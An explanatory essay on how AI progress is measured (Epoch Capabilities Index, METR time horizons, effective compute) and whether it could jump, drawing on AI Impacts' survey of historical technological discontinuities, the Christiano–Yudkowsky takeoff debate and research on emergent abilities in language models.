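# What could speed up AI progress, and whether it would come as a sudden jump

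## What drives AI progress and what counts as a sudden jump

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly and mostly steadily over the past decade. The best-known recent systems are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that read and write text, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers improve them with more computing power, more and better data, and better methods. Progress might continue at its present speed, speed up, or jump beyond what past trends would suggest. Three developments could cause such a jump: a large new supply of training data, AI systems that do scientific research (especially research on AI itself), and quantum computers. To judge them, we need to know what drives progress now, how researchers measure it, and what they mean by a jump.

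### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, made up of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of calculations that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The text goes in as tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. In training, the computer compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Researchers track progress using the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text kept out of the training data, so a lower loss is better.

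After this stage, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. Since 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a program marks the answer right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This produced "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI released the first two in September 2024.

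Computing power is the easiest of the three inputs to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their day) has been growing about fivefold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continue, the largest training runs must use a growing share of the hardware or keep getting longer, and neither can go on for ever.

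Data means the text, code and images a model learns from and, for reinforcement learning, tasks with checkable answers. Better methods are anything that gets more out of the same computation, such as a new network design or a better training technique. The two overlap. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists data quality among software improvements, so a cleaner dataset counts as both better data and a better method.

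The inputs affect a model's loss in a surprisingly regular way. A scaling law is a formula that predicts this loss from the model's size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit the formula to the losses of a series of small models, then use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. The curve is smooth but flattens, so further gains require multiplying the inputs, not just adding to them. If the inputs grow smoothly, the loss should fall smoothly too, which is one reason to expect steady progress. But loss is only an indirect measure of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to reaction time in people, which correlates weakly with intelligence, although nobody thinks that reacting twice as fast means being twice as clever.

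### Effective compute

Researchers often put computing power and methods on a single scale, called effective compute. A better method lets a model reach any given level of capability with less training compute, and the factor saved is the compute efficiency gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition of effective compute as this gain multiplied by training compute. If a new method cuts the compute needed to a third, the gain is 3, and a developer who uses 10²⁵ operations gets a model as capable as the old method would have produced with 3 × 10²⁵.

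The multiplication is valid only if a method cuts compute needs by the same factor at every scale, and the evidence is against that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) breaks the progress from 2017 to 2023 into separate innovations and extrapolates their effects to larger models. Two innovations could account for most of the gain. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token after another, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Both save proportionally more compute as training runs grow. So some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions may have come from applying a few of them with more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used for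 comparison, and can be enormous or zero.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges the same problem in its own estimate. Its model assumes that better methods raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. If they instead make the line relating compute to capability steeper, the gain is larger at larger compute budgets. The paper leaves the size of that effect to future work.

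*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two models of how methods and training compute determine capability. In the conventional model, C = A × T, capability is the product of the two. In the extreme alternative, better methods raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so if compute is fixed, capability eventually stops rising however good the methods become. That limit would apply to any AI system trying to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. More hopefully, the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit huge runs because they were planning huge runs, and that under a lasting shortage of compute they might find methods that suit small ones, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Until this is settled, it is best to treat effective compute as an exchange rate between methods and compute that holds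 near the scale at which it was estimated.

### Two yardsticks

Inputs are a poor measure of what a model can do, so researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark stops being useful once models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's overview of the index).

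Epoch AI's method resembles the one behind modern intelligence tests. It fits a capability C to each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness α to each benchmark, so that the expected score is an S-shaped function of α × (C − D). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. With a steepness of one, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 27%, and a model two units above it 88%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can link easy benchmarks to hard ones and place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they share no benchmark.

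Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. These values are arbitrary, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model's score can shift slightly when new results come in. A highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field, and developers can tune their models to the benchmarks.

The claim that a ten-point difference on the index always represents the same amount of progress assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. According to the essay on the missing y-axis, this assumption is doubtful in principle and only roughly true in practice. Benchmark designers also try to separate current models. If newer tests separate newer models more sharply, the index can bend upwards even if the underlying pace of progress hasn't changed.

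The second yardstick, the time horizon, comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI system should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for the rest. It runs each AI system six times on every task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

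A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

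The time horizon also leaves out much ordinary work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR makes them self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. A new hire is a fairer comparison than an experienced employee who knows the project. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Estimates are also imprecise at the top of the range. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

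The index and the time horizon largely describe the same progress, but they look very different when plotted over time. The index rises in roughly straight lines while the time horizon grows exponentially, and people have been reassured or alarmed depending on which they saw first. When the index was new, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. The forum essay illustrates the problem with taking hours at face value. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. On a plain scale of minutes, that single upgrade was a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

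### Three shapes of faster progress

Since September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Progress could be faster than that trend in three ways.

In a jump, or discontinuity, the index gains 28 points overnight and then goes back to rising by 14 a year. In a change of pace, the index gains 28 points a year from then on, instead of 14. In ever-faster growth, the yearly gain keeps increasing, from 14 points to 28 and then to 56.

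| Points gained since the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Jump | 42 | 56 | 70 |
| Change of pace | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| Ever-faster growth | 14 | 42 | 98 |

The jump puts AI two years ahead of the old trend and keeps it there. With the change of pace, AI gains a year on the old trend every year. Ever-faster growth produces no visible lead by the end of the first year, but by the end of the third AI is four years ahead and the lead is still growing. After two years, the jump and the change of pace have brought AI to the same level, so anyone who checks only then cannot tell which one happened.

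Real data can combine a step up with a steeper slope, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both when reasoning models arrived. Ever-faster growth can also look like a jump. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI development, makes this point about AI that helps to improve AI. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so this would not strictly be a discontinuity, but if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it would hardly be able to tell it from a jump.

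### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, because points on an index mean little to most people and cannot be compared with tonnes or miles per hour. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units and the trend was two units a year. A new invention then reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress, but five years have passed since the last record, so the jump is 95 years.

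Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time, it records no jump if a field stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once. A single leap doesn't change its estimate of the trend, but after two in a row the researchers generally accept that a faster trend has begun and measure later points against that. AI Impacts can therefore record a change of pace as one or two jumps before treating it as the new trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the more basic event is often a change in the growth rate, with the jump as its first sign.

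The index's trend line rises 14 points a year, so a model 5 points above it is a little over four months ahead. Ordinary variation around the trend can produce a lead of up to about that size. In early June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the 90% range for the next record-setting model ran from 3 points below the line to 5 above it. The length of the lead also depends on which trend is used. Models without reasoning had been gaining only 6 points a year, and at that rate 5 points is a lead of ten months.

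Measuring a jump in years removes much of the difficulty with the two yardsticks. Rescaling a yardstick changes the trend line too, so a model that arrives two years early on one version of the scale also arrives two years early on the other. The result still depends on how we think the trend would have continued, and that can make a large difference. Grace puts the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 some 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which curves ever more steeply upwards.

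AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it contains at least ten years of progress and large if it contains at least a hundred. These thresholds suit AI badly, though they make sense for bridges and ships, whose records go back generations. At the current pace, ten years of AI progress would be 140 points, nearly four times the 36-point gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126 points) to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162). A hundred years would be 1,400 points, on a scale whose current data go back only to models from 2023. A 2007 jump in computer chess, which AI Impacts puts at a bit over five years, misses even the lower threshold.

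A jump much smaller than the ten years of progress that counts as "substantial" would still matter to employers and regulators. A two-year jump is 28 points, which at the old rate of five points per doubling would multiply the time horizon almost fiftyfold, enough to go from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take more than a working week. For AI, it makes more sense to state a jump's size in months or years and ask whether it clearly exceeds the usual scatter.

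### In the laboratory, at release and in the world

A jump can also appear in public releases but not in the laboratory, or the reverse. If a company's internal models improve by a steady 14 points a year and it releases one every six months, the public sees gains of 7 points. If it releases nothing for two years, the public then sees a gain of 28 points in a day. AI Impacts' rule would not count that release as a jump, because two years had passed, but customers and competitors might still experience it as one. A laboratory can also make a sudden advance and release it in instalments. Public records are a poor guide to either case, because the measures of progress rely mainly on released models and METR warns against treating its list as complete.

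AI's effects on the world can also be more or less sudden than the progress in its capabilities. Some work is worth giving to a machine only if the machine almost never fails, and METR mentions tasks that need a success rate of 98% or more. A model that improves slowly from 95% to 98% has not jumped on any measure, but machines may take over a whole line of work within months. In other cases, a jump in capabilities affects the world only gradually.

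AI Impacts doubts that AI would have a sudden effect just because software is easy to copy, even though vast numbers of copies of the first highly capable system could soon be running. Almost all software is easy to copy, and new programs rarely cause upheaval, because each usually replaces one that was slightly worse. On this view, copying can amplify a jump that has already happened but can hardly create one. The argument is sound as long as the slightly worse predecessor existed and was in use. It is weaker if a company has kept its last few models to itself, because its newest model could then be much better than anything others are using.

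### A jump to human-level AI, or an explosion after it

Arguments about a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt arrival of powerful AI, often conflate two ideas that the researcher Ben Garfinkel named separately in *On Classic Arguments for AI Discontinuities*. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines the first as the hypothesis that AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until a sudden jump produces extremely capable ones. The jump is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes the second as the hypothesis that once the first highly capable system exists, AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence, far beyond human ability.

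A sudden jump to human-level AI and explosive progress afterwards could each happen without the other, and the arguments for them differ. One argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so that whoever finds it gets most of the benefit at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so intelligence would have to be unusual even among simple inventions. The argument for explosive progress afterwards is that better AI does better AI research, which creates a feedback loop. AI Impacts responds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate anything. It adds that it could change its mind if quantitative models of the loop predicted very fast growth.

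## How often technologies have jumped in the past

The most thorough count of past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. The researchers started from inventions that looked sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They thought of some themselves and offered the public a bounty for others. For each invention, they looked for a measure with historical data, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, and decided whether the earlier data looked like a straight line, an exponential curve or several periods of different growth. Then they calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came. They called a jump "robust" if that trend was clear enough to make the jump meaningful, since a point far above a ragged line may only reflect poor data.

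Grace reported the results for 37 trends (the group's own tables count 38). Ten events clearly put some trend more than a century ahead, and five more clearly put one ten to a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events produced jumps of at least ten years on paper, but in trends too noisy, short or sparse for anyone to be sure. These are the ten large ones:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
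|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second working cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across | 351 |
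| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Three of the largest

Before 1858, a message from New York to London took over a week by sea. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic could carry 98 words in 16 hours. That was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, the length AI Impacts chose. But at that speed, a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so a measure based on long documents would show no jump. The cable failed after about a month, and it took eight years to get another working.

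For the Pyramid of Djoser, the shape of the earlier trend matters more. The tallest human structures had taken seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, and the pyramid stood 62.5 metres high. The extra height represents about 43,000 years of progress if the earlier trend was a straight line, or about 11,500 if height grew by a steady percentage. The jump is very large either way, but the year figures are only rough estimates. Within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

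Before nuclear weapons, explosives had roughly quadrupled in power for their weight over a thousand years, doubling twice from half the power of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further eleven doublings that would have taken about 5,500 years at the old pace. Using its full data, AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace. However, it could not establish that nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, let alone that the cost fell suddenly.

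### What the large jumps had in common

Several jumps happened when a technology that had been improving steadily crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that the fastest ocean liners were averaging by 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes didn't have the range to cross non-stop until 1919. By then they had been getting faster for sixteen years, and the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner.

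The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. It flies unpowered for most of the way, so it must be going extremely fast to cross an ocean. The first one cut the travel time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve faster than planes could plausibly have predicted this jump, so a jump in the main trend need not come as a surprise.

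Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as size, than in measures closer to what people wanted from it. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Designers can greatly improve one feature if they are willing to sacrifice the others. The Paris Gun shot 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, wore out its barrels and carried a small payload. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds. A jump on one AI benchmark could be just as unrepresentative, which is a good reason to prefer broad measures of AI progress.

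New physics played a part in nuclear weapons and in the 1987 superconductor, though the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps overall. Jumps are more strongly linked to changes of pace. By Grace's quick count, 15 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. If the pattern holds, we should expect faster progress after a jump. But pace can also change without a jump. AI Impacts found that the longest bridge spans grew by 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and by 35 feet a year afterwards, with no clear turning point.

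### Why the survey gives an upper bound

About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump in general, because its researchers picked cases that looked sudden. They also studied some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps outside that period, which creates some bias in the other direction.

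Even in this selected group, a trend had on average only about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. But such jumps account for 14% of all the progress in the average trend. A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it produced a jump. Penicillin produced none in American syphilis deaths, partly because the earlier treatment already worked fairly well, and the clearest effect of the printing press was faster growth in the number of books.

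In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by reading about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. Nineteen seemed to have had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably hadn't. Sempere called the jumps in 12 of the technologies (24%) "big", and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves four in 50, which Sempere rounded to a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump. Sempere raised the figure to 30% for AI, but said the adjustment followed no principled method.

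Sempere admits that the judgements are subjective. *Added techprior database* (2020), the spreadsheet behind the estimate, lists the Wright brothers' advance in aviation as a "big" jump because they were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. That explains why they succeeded, but it doesn't measure how far ahead of the trend they were.

In the comments on Sempere's post, a member of AI Impacts objected that some categories, like robotics, are much broader than others, like condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it can easily have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked this and found that broad and narrow categories had big jumps equally often (24% in each), but that broad ones had medium-sized jumps almost three times as often. The objection is therefore partly valid, though less so for the headline figure.

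Another commenter thought the exercise nearly useless, because with enough hindsight almost anything looks continuous to somebody. European shipbuilders may have seen ships improve gradually, but that didn't help the Aztecs. This is a fair warning that gradual progress can still surprise people who aren't following it. But we still need to know how gradual progress has been to judge whether people who are following it would get any notice.

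A third dispute was about whether more spending could cause a jump. Sempere had suggested that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, might have been one. A commenter replied that OpenAI had just spent more to follow a known scaling law, and that even a sudden burst of spending could advance AI only by a limited amount. At the time, the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. A secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, might have cost $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. At the rate AI computing was already growing, that would have put the project slightly under four years ahead. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as a jump, though four years is a very long time in AI.

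### Is AI an exception?

A low rate of jumps across technologies would be weak evidence about AI if AI were unusually likely to jump. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that AI is and found none of them convincing, though it considers the question open.

The best-known argument for a sudden jump in AI comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees split just a few million years ago, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated at length what this means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that natural selection favored skills like chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, not nuclear engineering, and had time to change only a modest number of genes. He concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have made it better at a vast range of things at once, and that AI developers could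 come across a similar change.

AI Impacts replies that evolution did not select for the things humans are good at. It is unclear that humans are so far ahead of earlier hominids at what evolution did select for, which was surviving and getting on with others in the short term. Someone trying to build a creature with human skills from the start could probably have made one with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was only somewhat worse than us. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to better individual brains.

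Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines a version of this reply. A comment on the essay reduces the matter to whether a few simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at building up culture, and whether AI developers will try every simple, powerful change to their systems. If the answer to the first question is no, there is a sharp transition between chimpanzee-like and human-like minds, and AI systems may cross it as they grow. If the answer is yes, evolution missed easy improvements because it wasn't selecting for them, and we should expect a jump in AI only if developers miss them too. Nobody knows the answer to the first question. There is more reason for optimism about the second, because so many people are now looking for such changes.

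A related argument is that if the main difference between us and other apes is a bigger brain, more hardware may bring disproportionate gains. Among people, brain size correlates with intelligence, and modest differences in intelligence seem to matter a great deal for work like inventing new theories in physics. Perhaps a computer several times "larger" than a human brain would be far better at such work. AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware helps that much, developers will already be using an enormous amount by the time they reach any given level of ability, so progress would jump only if they suddenly had the chance to use more.

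A single missing insight might create such an opportunity. One reason to think intelligence is simple is that evolution found it fairly quickly. Another is that the mental steps needed for the board game Go may be most of what other intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, may already be the missing insight, in which case the remaining work is to add hardware and make adjustments. AI Impacts says it would take the argument more seriously if someone showed both that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

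The last argument is that the hardware for a jump may be in place before the software is. Developers use computing power to search for a good design, to train it and to run the finished system, and people usually assume that each step needs much less than the one before. If so, whoever finds the right design would already have enough hardware to train it and run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts' reply about easily copied software applies here too, since there would be no jump unless the new design was itself a jump. But existing hardware could matter even if no chips were idle, because a much better method could replace worse ones on all the chips running them. The more chips the world has, the bigger the effect would be.

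AI Impacts wrote these replies before it had finished its survey. At the time, it counted around five confirmed jumps of more than ten years. Several of the replies depend on jumps being very rare, because AI Impacts argues that if ordinary features of software caused jumps, we would see them everywhere. After the full survey, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Her finding weakens the replies a little, but someone who thinks AI is special still has to explain why.

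### Christiano's case for continuous change

AI Impacts also has an economic reason to expect smooth progress in what people care about most. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so they would reach it early, with a very expensive gun. Bullet speed would jump but value for money would barely change, which is the pattern nuclear weapons followed.

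Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on people's ratings, applies similar reasoning to AI in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would itself transform the world, so people would see enormous changes before the most powerful systems arrived.

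Christiano calls this "slow takeoff", but it is slow only by comparison. His test is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with the 3 to 4% that was normal at the time of the 2021 debate. Yudkowsky complains that the name is also misleading because Christiano presents slow takeoff as AI affecting the world *sooner*, when this means sooner relative to superintelligence, which people who hold this view usually expect later.

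The argument depends on competition. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have made huge profits by spending half as much on a weaker AI that would still transform it. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts that a newcomer can leap ahead where few people are working. He explains AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, this way: individual programmers had written many of the earlier programs, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He thinks even that jump equalled only a few years of progress. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expects trillions of dollars to have gone into it and easy improvements to be very hard to find.

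### Yudkowsky's case for abrupt change

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander traces this dispute to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to develop gradually, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that powerful AI will have predecessors, but denies that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were gliders, not powered planes that flew 80% slower.

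Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is the first nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and whether the reaction grows or shrinks depends on whether the multiplication factor is above or below one. Over ten thousand generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about one part in 22,000 of its starting size, while a factor of 1.001 makes it about 22,000 times larger. The first reactor went from just below the threshold to above it in about an hour. Yudkowsky expects AI that can improve itself to behave similarly.

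He also thinks society holds back the effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years, and a self-driving car earns nothing until the law allows it on the road. An AI able to get around such barriers would suddenly have effects that its slightly weaker predecessor didn't. He also doubts that investors find every promising path, so progress could still jump. The Wright brothers' plane and the first nuclear reactor were odd prototypes at the edge of much larger fields, and he thinks a decisive AI could be one too.

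The historical cases support both Yudkowsky and Christiano. With planes and missiles, steady progress led to a sudden jump once it crossed a threshold, as Yudkowsky says it can. But most of the jumps in the survey were in single features, and few were in overall performance or value, where Christiano's argument about investment applies. Whether AI's dangerous abilities arrive suddenly depends largely on whether companies are already paying to improve them. If they are, someone should be selling weaker versions before the dangerous ones appear.

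### What each of them expects to see

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | Doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Grows at roughly its usual rate until the very end |
| Income from a new AI product | Starts small, then grows smoothly | Could stagnate for years or leap |
| Source of the decisive system | The middle of a huge, crowded industry | Possibly a prototype that few others were working on |
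| The systems before it | Could do practically the same things, more slowly | Shared most of the technology but had far less effect |

Most of these differences would show up only late. Yudkowsky says he and Christiano both predict the near future by extending straight lines. Christiano objected that a view that allows for almost anything before the end shouldn't get credit each time something surprising happens. He suggested Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, as a test, and guessed that its income would quickly reach some figure below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he had no grounds to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap in two years, so they couldn't agree on a bet.

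Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one concrete disagreement, which Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that AI had met the standard.

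Christiano had said beforehand that this result would raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He had also said it would tell us little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The five problems the models solved were no harder than those AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed the gold medal or given much stronger evidence of a new ability.

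## Whether AI capabilities have jumped so far

One mathematics contest with six problems can't settle whether AI has jumped, but language models have taken many other tests. On some, scores stayed flat as the models grew and then rose sharply. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether something sudden happens inside the models or the scoring only makes it look that way.

### Abilities that appear as models grow

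In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities that small models lack and large models have, which they call emergent. As training compute increases, scores stay near the level of random guessing and then rise steeply. GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did clearly better.

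Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Getting a model to write out its working before answering was no better than asking for the answer directly until training compute reached about 10²³ operations. Training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones.

A model's failure at a task was also a poor guide to whether a larger model would fail. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with broadly the same design and about eight times the training compute. If abilities often arrive like this, a somewhat larger model could gain a dangerous ability that smaller models showed no sign of.

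### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that scoring methods had created many of these jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's chance of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly while a pass-or-fail score seems to jump.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns a mark only if every step is right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a mark is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power. Raising that accuracy from 80% to 90% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 35% to 60%. The table shows a series of imaginary models, each making half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

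| Mistakes per step | Score on ten-step problems | Score on hundred-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 20% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 0.6% | 94% | 53% |

The underlying improvement is steady, yet the hundred-step score is practically zero for the first three models. The fourth would probably look like a failure too, because a model with its success rate of 0.6% gets zero on a test of a hundred problems more than half the time. Longer problems delay the rise in scores without making it steeper.

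When Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted results using continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their tasks, the models' loss was falling at sizes where the scores were still flat. But they noted that sudden gains also occurred on classification tasks, where a lack of credit for partly correct working can't explain them. The loss curves also didn't show at what model size a score would start to rise sharply.

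Partial credit helps us see an ability coming, but it doesn't make the all-or-nothing score an illusion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the choice of measure also depends on what we mean by mastering a task. A bank transfer is useless if one of its ten digits is wrong. If a job needs every step to be correct, a sudden jump in the all-or-nothing score reflects a real jump in how useful the model is for that job, whatever the cause.

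### Sudden changes that better scoring doesn't remove

Later experiments found that some sudden jumps in scores did not disappear under smoother scoring. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar set of Chinese exam questions. Besides counting right answers, they recorded the probability each model gave to the correct choice and a continuous measure of its prediction error. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain threshold. An ability can still improve gradually after passing such a threshold.

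The evidence for sudden learning is stronger in experiments that train the same model many times. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained copies that differed only in their random starting values, and measured each copy's worst error on any single token of an answer. That measure can't jump unless the model's predictions do. Some copies had learned to add numbers and others hadn't, with few in between. A graph with one model per size could make it look as if the skill appears at a fixed size, when larger models may just be more likely to learn it.

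In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind sudden jumps in capability. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one, and a model has many attention heads, which each do this differently. They studied Pythia, a family of small public models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence by copying from earlier in the text. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next.

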